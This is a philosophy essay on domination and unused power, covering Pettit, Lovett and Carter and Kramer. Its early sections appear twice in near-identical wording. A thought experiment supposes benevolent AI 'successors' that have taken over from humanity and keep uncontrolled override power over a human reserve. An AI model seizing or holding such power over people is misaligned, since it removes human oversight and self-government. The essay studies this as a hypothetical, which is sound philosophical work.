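# Whether Power That Is Never Used Can Wrong the People Subject to It

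## What it means to hold power over someone and never use it

Political philosophers disagree about whether someone can wrong others merely by holding power over them and never using it. They usually start from a Roman example, the slave of a kindly master. Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher and the best-known defender of the Roman conception of freedom, described this slave in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk. The master is gentle and rather gullible, and he lets the slave, who can easily outwit him, do more or less anything. Suppose the master never gives an order in the slave's whole lifetime. What, if anything, is wrong with the slave's position?

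The Romans held that a slave whose master never interfered with him was still not free, since whatever he did, he did by his master's leave. Most modern readers will agree that something is wrong, but they can object to his situation on other grounds. The law counts him as property, his master may die and leave him to a brute, and his neighbours probably look down on him. Any one of these separate objections would be enough to condemn the arrangement. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl, who calls the wrongness of slavery and caste "heavily overdetermined". To find out whether unused power is objectionable in itself, we need exact terms and then an example without these other wrongs.

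### Interference, uncontrolled power and domination

If you are deciding whether to cycle to work, walk, or stay at home, another agent interferes with that choice, in Pettit's sense, by removing one of the options, replacing it with a different and usually worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Someone who runs over your bicycle removes the option of riding it. Someone who knifes the tyre replaces that option with a poorer one, riding after a repair. And if you are easily cowed, someone who tells you that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option.

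Philosophers disagree about what counts as interference. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two defenders of a rival theory of freedom, count only the removal of an option, while Philippe Van Parijs holds that people can interfere without knowing it. Pettit counts threats as interference, so a master who says "do that and I will sell you" has interfered even if he never sells anybody. A master who never uses his power therefore makes no threats either.

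Domination is the condition of being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit gave the standard definition in his book *Republicanism* (1997), and Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reproduces it. One party has dominating power over another to the extent that:

1. it has "the capacity to interfere",
2. it can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and
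3. the interference would fall on "certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

Pettit put two limits on the capacity to interfere that counts as domination. It must be more or less ready for use, so a villain who left his gun at home does not yet dominate the people he meets in the park. Its holder must also know about it. In another of Gädeke's examples, a man who walks through the park unaware that there is a gun in his bag dominates nobody. The people subject to the power need not know about it. On Pettit's account, a person who learns only afterwards that someone had been able to interfere in her basic liberties will recognise that she was badly placed all along.

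Pettit calls power "arbitrary" only to say that nothing checks it, but some critics have read the word as a moral criticism, as though domination were the power to interfere *wrongly*. Pettit later came to prefer "uncontrolled", and Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, accordingly describes you as free so long as others cannot interfere with you just as they please. You can therefore face a great deal of interference and still be in control of it. Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, uses the case of Ulysses, whose sailors bound him to the mast as they sailed past the Sirens and ignored his pleas to be let loose. They interfered with him thoroughly but did not dominate him, because they were faithfully serving an interest that he avowed.

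In Pettit's 1997 book, as Kelly (1999) reports in her review, interference is non-arbitrary when it tracks the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge those interests. On a quick reading, a master who would interfere only to serve interests that his slave had openly declared seems to pass this test. But he fails Swan's test for relations between two people, under which interference is arbitrary so far as the interferer "is not forced to" track the other's interests, since nobody forces the master to do so. (Whether a sufficiently settled goodwill could have the same effect as force is disputed.) The later vocabulary of control supports the same conclusion as Swan's test, because power is uncontrolled when the person subject to it cannot check it, however well the holder means.

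A person can be dominated in some choices and not others, and domination comes in degrees. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire you for speaking out about the government but lets everyone speak as they like at election time. You depend on the employer's will when you speak, though perhaps not when you choose whom to marry. Pettit allows that any such dependence may be somewhat bad, but he thinks it becomes clearly objectionable only when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, associating with others, moving house and getting access to material resources. At that point another agent dominates you as a person, not only in particular choices.

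The kindly master meets all three conditions. He can interfere whenever he likes and knows it, the slave has no way to check him, and his power covers almost everything the slave might want to do. The definition does not depend on how likely he is to use that power.

### Two conceptions of freedom

Philosophers who define freedom as non-interference say that you are free to the extent that no one interferes with your options. On that view, a slave with a kindly master is very free as long as the master stays kind, perhaps freer than a citizen with a strict employer and heavy taxes. Republicans (the word doesn't refer to a political party here) define freedom as non-domination, which means that you are free only if no one has uncontrolled power to interfere with your options. The historian Quentin Skinner, who helped start the modern revival of this view, calls it liberty as independence.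 According to *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review of his 2025 book in Engelsberg Ideas, it doesn't matter on this view whether the husband is kind, the slave master benevolent or the despot enlightened.

The republican conception of freedom differs in kind from the non-interference view, rather than only setting a stricter standard. Saenz (2008), in *Republicanism*, notes that Pettit treats interference and domination as "different evils", and either can occur without the other. The kindly master dominates without interfering, while Ulysses' sailors interfere without dominating. The two conceptions therefore also have different implications for law. Jeremy Bentham, whom Pettit credits with first stating the non-interference view clearly, concluded that every law takes away some liberty because every law constrains. Republicans deny that a law makes citizens unfree at all if they properly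 control it.

The quarrel had practical consequences in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. By the standard of non-interference, the colonists had won almost completely on that tax. Pettit told Mounk that the declaration was still one of their great complaints, because Parliament was announcing that it remained the boss and merely happened to be a kindly one. According to Kelly, Bentham and other opponents of independence argued that Britain interfered with the colonists no more than it did with its citizens at home.

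Republicans have arguments for preferring their conception of freedom, but the definitions alone do not settle the dispute. A defender of freedom as non-interference can accept Pettit's definition of domination, agree that the slave suffers it, and still deny that being dominated makes him less free.

### Four claims about unused power

Even among people who think that there is something wrong with the slave's position, "something wrong" can mean at least four things:

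- unused power makes the people under it less free;
- it is bad for them;
- they have a complaint about it;
- its holder wrongs them by having it.

Writers on domination often slide from one of these claims to the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that theorists more often assume that domination is unjust than explain why, and suggests that this is because their standard examples (slavery, tyranny, men's power over women under patriarchy) are also standard examples of injustice. But one can accept some of the four claims and reject others.

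Unused power might make people less free without harming them. If a neighbour could at any moment stop you from doing something you will never want to do, a republican may say that you are slightly less free, but it would be odd to add that your life is going worse. Unused power might also be bad for people for reasons unconnected with their options. In a passage Gädeke quotes, Pettit writes that the terrible evil of domination goes beyond restricting choice, because it deprives a person of the ability to command attention and respect. Someone could find that persuasive and think that the word "freedom" adds nothing to it.

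Something can be bad for you without giving you a complaint. Disease and bad weather are bad for people, but nobody has a complaint against them, because a complaint needs someone who could be expected to answer it.

People easily overlook the difference between having a complaint about someone's power and having been wronged by that person. Pettit insists that there can be a complaint without an offender. When nature or a new technology leaves some people at the mercy of others, their complaint may properly be addressed to a bystander such as the state, which did not cause the problem but could fix it. His discussion of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* suggests how this might apply to a marriage. The law and culture of the time give Nora's husband Torvald great power over her. Suppose that he is entirely well disposed towards her and even regrets having that power. I think it is at least arguable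 that Nora then has a serious complaint against the lawmakers and not much of one against Torvald.

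## What it means to hold power over someone and never use it

Political philosophers disagree about whether holding power over people without using it can wrong them. They usually start from a Roman example, the slave of a kindly master. Philip Pettit, a Princeton philosopher and the best-known defender of the Roman idea of freedom, described this slave to Mounk in the interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. The master is gentle and very gullible, he lets the slave do more or less anything, and the slave can easily outwit him. Suppose the master never gives an order in the slave's whole life. What, if anything, is wrong with the slave's position?

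The Romans held that a slave whose master never interfered with him was still not free, since whatever he did, he did by his master's permission. Most modern readers will agree that something is wrong here, but they may not be objecting to the unused power. The law counts the slave as property, his master may die and leave him to a brutal owner, and his neighbours probably look down on him. These are separate objections, and any of them would be enough to condemn the arrangement. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, quotes the philosopher Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". Finding out whether unused power is objectionable in itself requires exact terms and then an example without these other wrongs.

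### Interference, uncontrolled power and domination

Suppose you are deciding whether to cycle to work, walk, or stay at home. In Pettit's sense, another agent interferes with that choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different and usually worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Someone who runs over your bicycle removes the option of riding it. Someone who slashes the tyre leaves you with a worse option, riding after a repair. If you are easily cowed, someone who tells you that only idiots ride bikes misrepresents the option.

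Philosophers disagree about what counts as interference. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of the republican theory, count only the removal of an option, while Philippe Van Parijs holds that people can interfere without knowing it. On Pettit's account, threats also count. A master who says "do that and I will sell you" has already interfered, even if he never sells anybody. So a master who leaves his power wholly unused makes no threats either.

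Domination is the condition of being subject to another agent's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the agent uses it. Pettit gave the standard definition in his book *Republicanism* (1997), and Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, reproduces it. One party has dominating power over another to the extent that:

1. it has "the capacity to interfere",
2. it can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and
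3. the interference would fall on "certain choices that the other is in a position to make".

Pettit required that the capacity be more or less ready for use and that its holder know about it. A villain who owns a gun but left it at home does not yet dominate the people he meets in the park. In another of Gädeke's examples, a man strolls through the park unaware that there is a gun in his bag, and he dominates nobody. The people subject to the capacity need not know about it. On Pettit's account, a person who learns only afterwards that someone had been able to interfere in her basic liberties will recognise that she was badly placed all along.

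Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, though some critics have read the word as a moral criticism, as though domination were the power to interfere *wrongly*. He later preferred "uncontrolled", and Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, similarly explains that you are free so long as others cannot interfere with you just as they please. Others can therefore interfere with you a great deal without dominating you, provided you control the interference. Swan (2003), in *Three Concepts of Political Liberty*, uses the case of Ulysses, whose sailors bound him to the mast as they sailed past the Sirens and ignored his pleas for release. They did not dominate him, because they were faithfully serving an interest that he himself avowed.

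In 1997, as Kelly (1999) reports in her review of Pettit's book, interference counted as non-arbitrary when it tracked the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judged those interests. On a quick reading, a master who would interfere only to serve interests that the slave had openly declared seems to pass this test. In Swan's version for relations between two people, interference is arbitrary to the extent that nothing forces the interferer to track the other's interests. The master fails this version because nobody forces him to do anything, though it is disputed whether a sufficiently settled goodwill could take the place of force. The later vocabulary of control fits Swan's version, since power is uncontrolled when the person subject to it cannot check it, however well the holder means.

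You can be dominated in some choices and not in others, and to different degrees. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire you for speaking out about the government but lets you say what you like at election time. You depend on the employer's will when you speak, though perhaps not when you choose whom to marry. Pettit allows that any such dependence may be somewhat bad, but he thinks it is clearly objectionable only when it affects the basic liberties. These are the choices that matter for flourishing in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, associating with others, moving house and getting access to material resources. An agent with that power over your basic liberties dominates you as a person, not merely in a particular choice.

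The kindly master meets all three conditions. He can interfere whenever he likes, he knows it, the slave has no way to restrain him, and his power covers almost everything the slave might want to do. The definition does not take into account how likely he is to use that power.

### Two conceptions of freedom

Philosophers who define freedom as non-interference say that you are free so far as no one interferes with your options. On that view, a slave is very free for as long as his kindly master leaves him alone, perhaps freer than a citizen with a strict employer and a heavy tax bill. Republicans (the term is unrelated to any political party) define freedom as non-domination, which means you are free only if no one has uncontrolled power to interfere with your options. The historian Quentin Skinner, whose work helped start the modern revival of this view, calls it liberty as independence.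 According to *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review of his 2025 book in Engelsberg Ideas, it makes no difference on this view whether a husband is kind, a slave master benevolent or a despot enlightened.

The republican conception differs from the non-interference conception in more than strictness. Saenz (2008) notes in *Republicanism* that interference and domination are "different evils" for Pettit, and either can occur without the other. The kindly master dominates without interfering, while Ulysses' sailors interfere without dominating. The two conceptions therefore also lead to different verdicts on law. Jeremy Bentham, whom Pettit credits with the first clear statement of the non-interference view, concluded that law itself makes people unfree because it constrains them. Republicans deny that a law makes citizens unfree when they properly control it.

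In the 1760s, the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Judged by non-interference alone, the colonists had almost completely won on that tax. Pettit told Mounk that the declaration was still one of their great complaints, because Parliament was announcing that it remained the boss and just happened to be a kind one in this case. According to Kelly, Bentham and other opponents of independence argued that the British government interfered with the colonists no more than it did with people in Britain.

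Republicans have arguments for preferring their conception of freedom, but the definitions alone do not show that it is correct. Someone who understands freedom as non-interference can accept Pettit's definition of domination, agree that the slave is dominated, and still deny that this makes him less free.

### Four claims about unused power

Even among people who think that there is something wrong with the slave's position, "something wrong" can mean at least four things:

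- unused power makes the people under it less free;
- it is bad for them;
- they have a complaint about it;
- its holder wrongs them by having it.

It is easy to assume that each of these four claims implies the next, but one can accept some and reject others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that theorists more often assume that domination is unjust than explain why, probably because their standard examples (slavery, tyranny, men's power over women under patriarchy) are also prime examples of injustice.

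Whether unused power makes people less free is a separate question from whether it harms them. If a neighbour could at any moment stop you from doing something you will never want to do, a republican may say that you are slightly less free, but it would be odd to add that your life is going worse. Unused power might also be bad for people for reasons unconnected with their options. In a passage that Gädeke quotes, Pettit writes that the terrible evil of domination goes beyond restricting choice, because it also deprives a person of the ability to command attention and respect. Someone could find that persuasive and think that the word "freedom" adds nothing to it.

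Something can be bad for you without giving you a complaint, because a complaint needs someone who ought to answer it. Disease and bad weather are bad for people, for example, but they have no grievance against a disease or the weather.

Someone subject to unused power may have a complaint without having one against the power-holder. Pettit insists that a complaint need not have an offender. Where nature or a new technology leaves some people without the means to look after themselves, they may properly address their complaint to a bystander such as the state, which did not cause the problem but could put it right. He also discusses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law and culture of the time give Torvald great power over his wife, but Pettit supposes that he is entirely well disposed towards her and may even regret the power that the law gives him.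 Nora might then have a serious complaint against the lawmakers and not much of one against Torvald. So even a completely successful argument that unused power takes away freedom would not yet show that its holder wrongs anybody.

### The reserve case

The slave example mixes ownership, forced labour and contempt with the unused power. A cleaner example leaves them out. Suppose that AI systems have taken over from humanity as the most powerful agents. Call them the successors. They are benevolent, and they have guaranteed humans a reserve, a share of territory and resources in which humans govern themselves: people there hold elections, pass laws, run schools and courts, and quarrel about all of it. Four things are true of this arrangement:

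- the successors can override any decision that anyone makes in the reserve, and the humans have no means of stopping them;
- the humans know this;
- no override has ever happened;
- the chance that one ever will is very small.

The case specifies that the humans know about the power because republicans differ about how much such knowledge matters. Skinner, expounding the tradition in a piece for the British Academy, located servitude in *knowing* that we are free to act only because someone else has chosen not to stop us, whereas for Pettit the people under the power need not be aware of it. Since the humans are well informed, the case fits both accounts. No override has happened, so there is no past interference to resent and, since threats count as interference, no threat either. An override is unlikely because of what the successors are like, and no wall or treaty prevents one.

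The case leaves some other details unspecified. If the successors seized the world by force, humans have a grievance about the seizure whatever one thinks of unused power, so that grievance is best set aside. One can vary whether the people in the reserve fear or flatter the successors, and whether anybody regards those people as inferior, to see what difference this makes.

By the 1997 definition, the successors dominate the humans. They have a capacity ready for use, they know they have it, the humans cannot check it, and it extends to every basic liberty. The stipulation covers personal decisions as well as the reserve's collective ones, which answers the objection that the successors could override mostly the latter. Pettit is in any case happy to assume that where the domination of a collective matters, it matters because of its effect on the members.

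That verdict is an inference from the definition. Philosophers developed their theories of domination for slavers, tyrants, husbands, employers and states, and little of the literature discusses a reserve. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy touches on automated power, its example is an algorithm that sets a warehouse or delivery worker's workload and penalties. Robert Sparrow's argument that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master is closer, but it also concerns a different arrangement. These writers' views on the reserve have to be inferred from their general arguments, and they might well dispute the inference.

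Republicans such as Pettit hold that unused power takes away freedom merely by existing, which suggests that the humans in the reserve are unfree however long the successors leave them alone. Defenders of the probability view, such as Jeremy Waldron, hold that such power reduces freedom only in proportion to the chance of its use, so it would reduce freedom very little in the reserve. Gädeke quotes Waldron as saying that "the prospect of interference, not the mere potential" is what counts. Defenders of the equality view, most prominently Niko Kolodny, object to being set beneath another person. Kolodny thinks that only individual, natural persons can stand in that relation, so it is an open question whether the successors could be anyone's superiors in his sense.

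## The republican view: unused power already takes freedom away

Republicans have to show that the kindly master's power takes away the slave's freedom, not just his dignity or safety. Their best-known argument starts from an idea of their opponent Isaiah Berlin, the Oxford philosopher who gave freedom as non-interference its most influential modern statement. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. On his account, you are free in a choice so far as all the doors in front of you are open, including the ones you don't intend to use.

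Thomas Hobbes had taken a narrower view in *Leviathan*, where only an obstacle to what a man "has a will to" do makes him unfree. Berlin objected that views of this kind imply that a prisoner who longs to escape can become free by training himself to appreciate prison life. But his cell would still be locked, so he would not be free. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, calls this objection "devastating" and adds that Berlin seems not to have recognised that it applies to Hobbes.

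### From liking the cell to charming the doorkeeper

In an article of 2011 on Berlin, Pettit turned the prisoner against Berlin himself. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A prisoner does not become free by coming to like his cell.
2. The reason is that freedom in a choice requires every option to be open, whichever one the chooser happens to prefer.
3. Now put a doorkeeper in charge of the doors, who can shut any of them at his own discretion, and suppose that the prisoner charms him into leaving them open.
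4. Charm changes what the doorkeeper wants, much as adaptation changed what the prisoner wanted, and it can no more make the prisoner free.
5. So the options must be open whatever the chooser prefers and whatever anyone else prefers him to choose, which requires that there be no doorkeeper.

The best place to object is the comparison in step 4. A man who has learned to love his cell still can't leave it, but a man who has charmed the doorkeeper can. So someone who understands freedom as non-interference can agree with Berlin about adaptation and still hold that successful charm gives a person real options. Defenders of the probability view add that a man who must flatter his way out has lost the option of leaving without flattering anyone. Republicans answer that he leaves by permission, which the doorkeeper can withdraw at any time. This answer already assumes that an option you hold at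 someone else's pleasure is not fully yours. The argument probably works best on people who share Berlin's reaction to the prisoner but have never asked themselves why.

Even if the doorkeeper liked the prisoner at first sight and he never had to grovel, the doorkeeper would still be deciding whether he could leave. Pettit applies this to freedom of speech, which he says requires that you be able to say what you think or say nothing, regardless of what you or anyone else would prefer. If a bouncer lets everybody through, people get through because the bouncer is in a good mood, and Pettit concludes that the bouncer is ultimately in charge.

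He grants that Hobbes, Berlin and the republicans all offer recognisable theories of freedom. Each treats freedom as the absence of outside hindrance, and each counts a hindrance even when it is morally right or the person welcomes it. He does not think ordinary language can settle which theory to choose, so he asks which one makes freedom demanding and important enough to serve as a standard for laws and institutions. He thinks the republican theory does best.

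A critic could reply that it is strange to praise a definition for being demanding, since anyone can make an ideal more demanding by adding conditions. Pettit therefore needs an independent reason for adding this one. The doorkeeper example provides one reason. He also thinks non-domination supports such a rich account of a just state that political philosophy may need no other value, though this reason will be less persuasive to someone who finds that account unattractive.

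The added condition applies only to other agents. A landslide across the road may stop you from getting to work, but neither Berlin nor Pettit would say it makes you unfree. Berlin stipulates that only constraints imposed by agents count. Pettit derives the restriction from the idea of control, since a landslide controls nobody. He still thinks landslides, illness and poverty matter to freedom, because a person who lacks the capacity to take an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice.

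### Control by standing watch

It may seem odd to say that someone controls your choice while doing nothing. In 2008 Pettit used a table of four cases to explain how this can happen. Suppose that A is choosing between two options and B has the power to interfere with either. To make it concrete, let A be a journalist deciding whether to attack a minister in print or to praise him, and let B be a censor who reads every article before publication. A version of the table would then look like this:

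| | A decides to attack the minister | A decides to praise the minister |
|---|---|---|
| **B would stop an attack** | B interferes | B does nothing, but would have stopped an attack |
| **B would let either article through** | B does nothing | B does nothing |

In the top right-hand case, B would interfere with one option, but A happens to choose the other. The journalist admires the minister and writes a glowing article, which the censor passes unchanged. If the journalist had written anything but praise, the censor would have stepped in. The censor therefore controls the journalist's choice even though he does not interfere.

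Unlike a threat, standing watch doesn't depend on the other person knowing about it. A threat has to be heard because it works by changing what he thinks about his options, but a censor who stands watch gets his way even if the journalist doesn't know the censor exists.

This journalist seems clearly unfree, and Berlin can agree. The censor would block an attack, and the journalist would notice this if he tried to publish one. He is like the prisoner who has come to like his cell. Careful defenders of freedom as non-interference can also count an option as closed when someone would block any attempt to take it, so they can agree with republicans about the top row of the table. The two sides disagree about the bottom row, where a lenient censor has the same power but would let either article through.

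Pettit now describes the difference as one between *active* control and *virtual* or *standby* control. One agent actively controls another by hindering an option in advance, or by being disposed to hinder it if the other selects it. The censor who stands watch has active control. An agent has standby control when he imposes no hindrance but could impose one if he wanted to. The lenient censor has standby control, which is weaker than standing watch despite the similar names.

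Pettit holds that standby control is enough to make a choice unfree. The journalist under the lenient censor can print his attack, but only because the censor is willing to let him. If the censor changed his mind, the journalist would move from the bottom row to the top, although nothing about the journalist, his newspaper or his legal rights had changed. In his 2026 paper, Pettit says people in this position have latitude but lack liberty.

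Some readers will say that the lenient censor controls the journalist, and others that he merely *could* control him. The table doesn't settle which is right. It shows that control can exist without interference, which defeats the simplest objection to the republican view, but the case of the lenient censor requires the further argument about the doorkeeper.

### Why the free person comes before the free choice

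Pettit starts with the idea of a free person, rather than adding up the choices in which nobody dominates her. Part of his reason is historical. The Romans treated *libertas* as equivalent to citizenship, so the *liber*, the free person, was the citizen, and in republican writing the free person is someone who can walk tall among others. Cicero, the Roman statesman and philosopher, wrote that if liberty "isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all". If freedom were the sum of a person's free choices, hardly any two citizens would have the same total, and it would be difficult to make sense of their being equally free.

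The total would also be nearly impossible to work out. Power over a choice may last a minute or a lifetime, and its holder may or may not use it. He may be able to remove an option, or only to penalise or misrepresent it, and interfering may be more or less difficult and dangerous for him. Pettit even allows that an agent's ability to interfere depends on how congenial he finds intrusion. There is no agreed way to combine these factors into a single score for one choice, let alone for a life.

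Pettit therefore defines a free person by a status. People with this status enjoy non-domination across an adequate range of choices, which he calls breadth. They enjoy it because of adequate safeguards, which he calls depth. Both must be equal to what others have. One person with the status may travel by private plane and another by bus, and one may suffer a crime that another escapes, provided that the same system protects both. Pettit says even a convict can keep the status if prisoners still live under the security system that others enjoy, though it now restrains them.

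The second half of the definition requires that others leave you alone in the choices that count *because of* the safeguards. A slave whose master happens to be kind is left alone without having the safeguards, so by this definition the slave is unfree even if the master never uses his power.

### The basic liberties

The choices that count are the basic liberties, which everyone must be able to exercise at the same time. Nobody can have a liberty to take whatever they want, or to drive on whichever side of the road they prefer, because people cannot all do these things together. The choices must also remain appealing when many people make them. If everyone at a meeting could speak whenever they wished, there would be little point in speaking. Rules solve both problems by defining a version of the liberty that everyone can use, as the rules of the road do for driving and a code of procedure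 does for debate.

Pettit thinks that a society needs to list only the liberties from which others follow. The liberty to communicate what you think already includes the liberty to call the mayor a fool, unless doing so would undercut somebody else's basic liberties. His fuller list includes freedom of thought, religion and speech, and the freedom to change one's occupation. He leaves the details to each society's laws and customs, and a Roman citizen's list would not suit anybody living now.

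If a society could protect some further liberty for everyone and doesn't, its list of protected liberties is too short, and some people will be able to dominate others in the choices the list leaves out.

### The eyeball test

No law can make interference impossible, so republicans need to say how much protection is enough. Under Pettit's eyeball test, people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. He admits that some cultures consider eye contact rude, and says the phrase stands for the possibility of mutual respect.

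Whether people pass the test depends on whether they have good reason for fear or deference, not on how they feel. A very timid man passes if the law protects him well, even if he trembles before his neighbours. A defiant slave who looks his master in the eye fails because he has good reason for fear, even if he feels none. The reason for deference matters too. Deferring to someone because you want her to love you, or because you hope she will pay for your opera house, has no bearing on whether you are free.

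Passing the test doesn't require complete insulation. Pettit allows that people can relate as equals even if some could still impose trivial penalties on others. He thinks social norms may sometimes substitute for law in preventing more serious interference. A rich man may be able to make his neighbour's life difficult, but the prospect of being slighted or ostracised can be "manifestly enough" to hold him back. Kolodny has suggested that republicans really want insulation from encroachment, but Pettit sees no basis for this.

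The test does not require equal wealth, but Pettit wants the law to guarantee a basic level of resources, because someone who is hungry or homeless may have to accept whatever terms a benefactor offers. He also wants it to guarantee education and legal counsel, to protect people in particular positions, such as spouses and employees, and to let them protect themselves by divorcing or forming unions.

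Any state strong enough to provide all this is strong enough to dominate its citizens itself. Pettit's remedy is to leave the state its power but put its decisions under the people's control, through devices such as elections, entrenched rights, and courts and a free press that let people contest decisions. He proposes a second test, the tough-luck test, to judge whether this control is adequate. People who lose out under a law should have reason to think that it was just tough luck, and not the result of a hostile or indifferent will. They can have that reason only if they share equally in controlling whoever made the law.

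One weakness of the eyeball test is that it lets local standards decide what counts as "good reason for fear." People commonly judge whether a fear is reasonable partly by how likely the feared thing is, and republicans refuse to treat likelihood as decisive. A reason to defer may suit their purpose better than a reason to fear. A slave whose master is gentle may have little to fear this year, but he still has an excellent reason to stay on the master's good side.

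### Lovett's account: dependence on a relationship

Not all republicans explain domination as Pettit does. In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), the political theorist Frank Lovett holds that people undergo domination to the extent that they are "dependent on a social relationship" in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. He regards domination as a great evil that we ought to reduce as much as possible, whereas Pettit wants everyone to reach the same adequate status.

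Lovett's definition requires the parties to stand in a social relationship, which means that what one of them does depends to some extent on what the other does. One party must also have more power than the other, and that power must be arbitrary. Pettit could accept most of this. The distinctive condition is that the weaker party depends on the relationship, which Lovett measures by how burdensome it would be to leave. Leaving need not be impossible, but it must be unreasonably burdensome.

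Suppose that an employer can fire anyone at will, in a town where equally good jobs are easy to find. Lovett counts the difficulty of leaving as part of domination itself, so on this view a worker there suffers little of it, because she doesn't depend much on this particular job. Pettit also thinks that being able to leave easily helps, which is why he favours laws that allow divorce. But he sees it as one safeguard among many, and thinks that while she holds the job, the employer still has power over any choice that would get her fired.

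The two theories also differ on passing encounters. Pettit counts a burglar's or mugger's temporary advantage as a kind of control, though he thinks enduring advantages of wealth, sex or race matter more. Lovett's theory requires dependence on a social relationship, and it is harder to see how a walker depends on one with a mugger she has never met and will never meet again. One could argue that she does, very briefly, since she can't safely walk away from a loaded gun. But the theory fits marriages, workplaces and slavery much better than muggings, and Lovett's readers might well regard that as an advantage.

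### What the view implies for the reserve

In the reserve, every door is open, but the successors are the doorkeepers. Humans there can vote, marry, publish and move house as they please, and on Pettit's account they can do so because the successors are content to let them. The arguments about the prisoner seem to answer the obvious objections. If the humans come to love their life in the reserve, that is adaptation, which Berlin himself refused to count as liberation. If the successors are fond of the humans, the humans' choices still depend on what the successors want. It also wouldn't help if the successors, like Torvald, regretted having the power.

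This verdict depends on the successors being agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neorepublicans tend to hold that only something able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires can dominate anyone. The reserve case describes the successors as agents, so they qualify. If no AI system had beliefs or desires, republicans would have to say the humans are like people living near a volcano, who are in danger but not under anyone's control.

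The people of the reserve might still be free persons in relation to one another. With good courts and fair elections they could look each other in the eye, and their own government might pass the tough-luck test. But for Pettit, someone is a free person only relative to a particular society, and republicans would object to the arrangement whether or not the successors belong to the humans' society. If they do, that society has members whom nobody else can check. If they don't, the relation is more like that between a weak nation and a strong one, and Pettit thinks that peoples, too, should enjoy non-domination in relation to one another.

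Republicans object that the humans have no share in controlling how the successors use their power. The size of that power is not the objection, because a modern state also has overwhelming power over each of its citizens, and Pettit believes that citizens can be free under it. If the humans could contest an override before a body that the successors had to obey, or could remove the decision-makers responsible, they might pass the tough-luck test when a decision went against them. As things stand, they would have to hope that the successors meant well. They would be right about that, given what the successors are like, but republicans think that free people shouldn't have to rely on such goodwill.

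Lovett's account gives a less certain result. If the humans have a social relationship with the successors, they depend on it completely, because they cannot move beyond the successors' reach. It is less clear, though, that they have one. Successors who trade with the reserve, supply its medicines or negotiate over its borders plainly have such a relationship with the humans. But if the successors lived far away, wanted nothing from the humans and took no notice of what they did, the humans might adjust their lives to the successors without the successors adjusting to them. Lovett could then deny that the successors dominate the humans. Pettit would still say they do, because he asks only whether someone has the power to interfere at will.

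The eyeball test is also harder to apply than the definition of domination. The successors' power gives the humans reason for fear only if there is some chance the successors will use it, and here that chance is very small. The humans have little reason for deference either, if nothing they could say or do would lose them the successors' goodwill. But Pettit ties a free person's status to safeguards. The norms and pressures he accepts in place of law restrain the powerful from outside, and no one can ostracise the successors. His remark that an agent's ability to interfere varies with how congenial the agent finds interfering might help the successors' case, though republicans disagree about whether settled goodwill can ever serve as a safeguard.

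The clearest example of control without interference doesn't help republicans either. The censor who stands watch would have acted if the journalist had written something else, so his power shapes what the journalist can do even when he leaves the article alone. The successors would not have acted, whatever the humans had chosen. They would not have overridden the reserve if it had elected a different government, banned their favourite music or voted to teach its children that the successors don't exist. The successors have standby control but are not standing watch, so they belong with the lenient censor in the bottom row of the 2008 table.

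To call the humans unfree, republicans therefore have to suppose instead that the humans choose as they do now and the *successors'* wishes change. They hold that freedom must survive that change too, even when it is extremely unlikely. Pettit's principled reason is that a choice is not your own if it depends on another's will, and in 2026 he also distinguished between kinds of possible interference. But the censor example is persuasive because of what the censor would do if the journalist chose differently, and nothing in the reserve corresponds to that.

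## The probability view: unused power matters only as far as it makes interference likely

Defenders of the probability view disagree with republicans about the lenient censor, who could block the journalist's article but would let it through. They hold that he reduces the journalist's freedom only to the extent that he is likely to change his mind and block the article. The journalist loses a good deal of freedom if the chance of that is even, but almost none if it is one in a million.

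Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have worked out this view in the most detail, building on Hillel Steiner. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett 2022) traces it to Hobbes's idea that liberty is the absence of external impediments to motion. Carter and Kramer also start from physical movement. For them, how free you are depends on the range of bodily movements that nobody prevents you from making. Unlike Hobbes, they include movements you don't want to make.

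### What Carter and Kramer count

Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, first defines freedom and unfreedom for single actions. You are free to do something if and only if you are able to do it. You are unfree to do it if you would be able to do it but for what others do, or are disposed to do, whether or not you ever try. Kramer can't run a mile in under three minutes, but nobody is stopping him, so he calls this a mere inability rather than unfreedom.

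Because dispositions count, the definition covers some unused power. If a master would bolt the door as soon as his slave walked towards it, the slave is unfree to leave, even if he never tries to and doesn't know what the master would do. Kramer also drops Pettit's requirement that interference be intentional, so people who block your road by accident make you unfree to use it.

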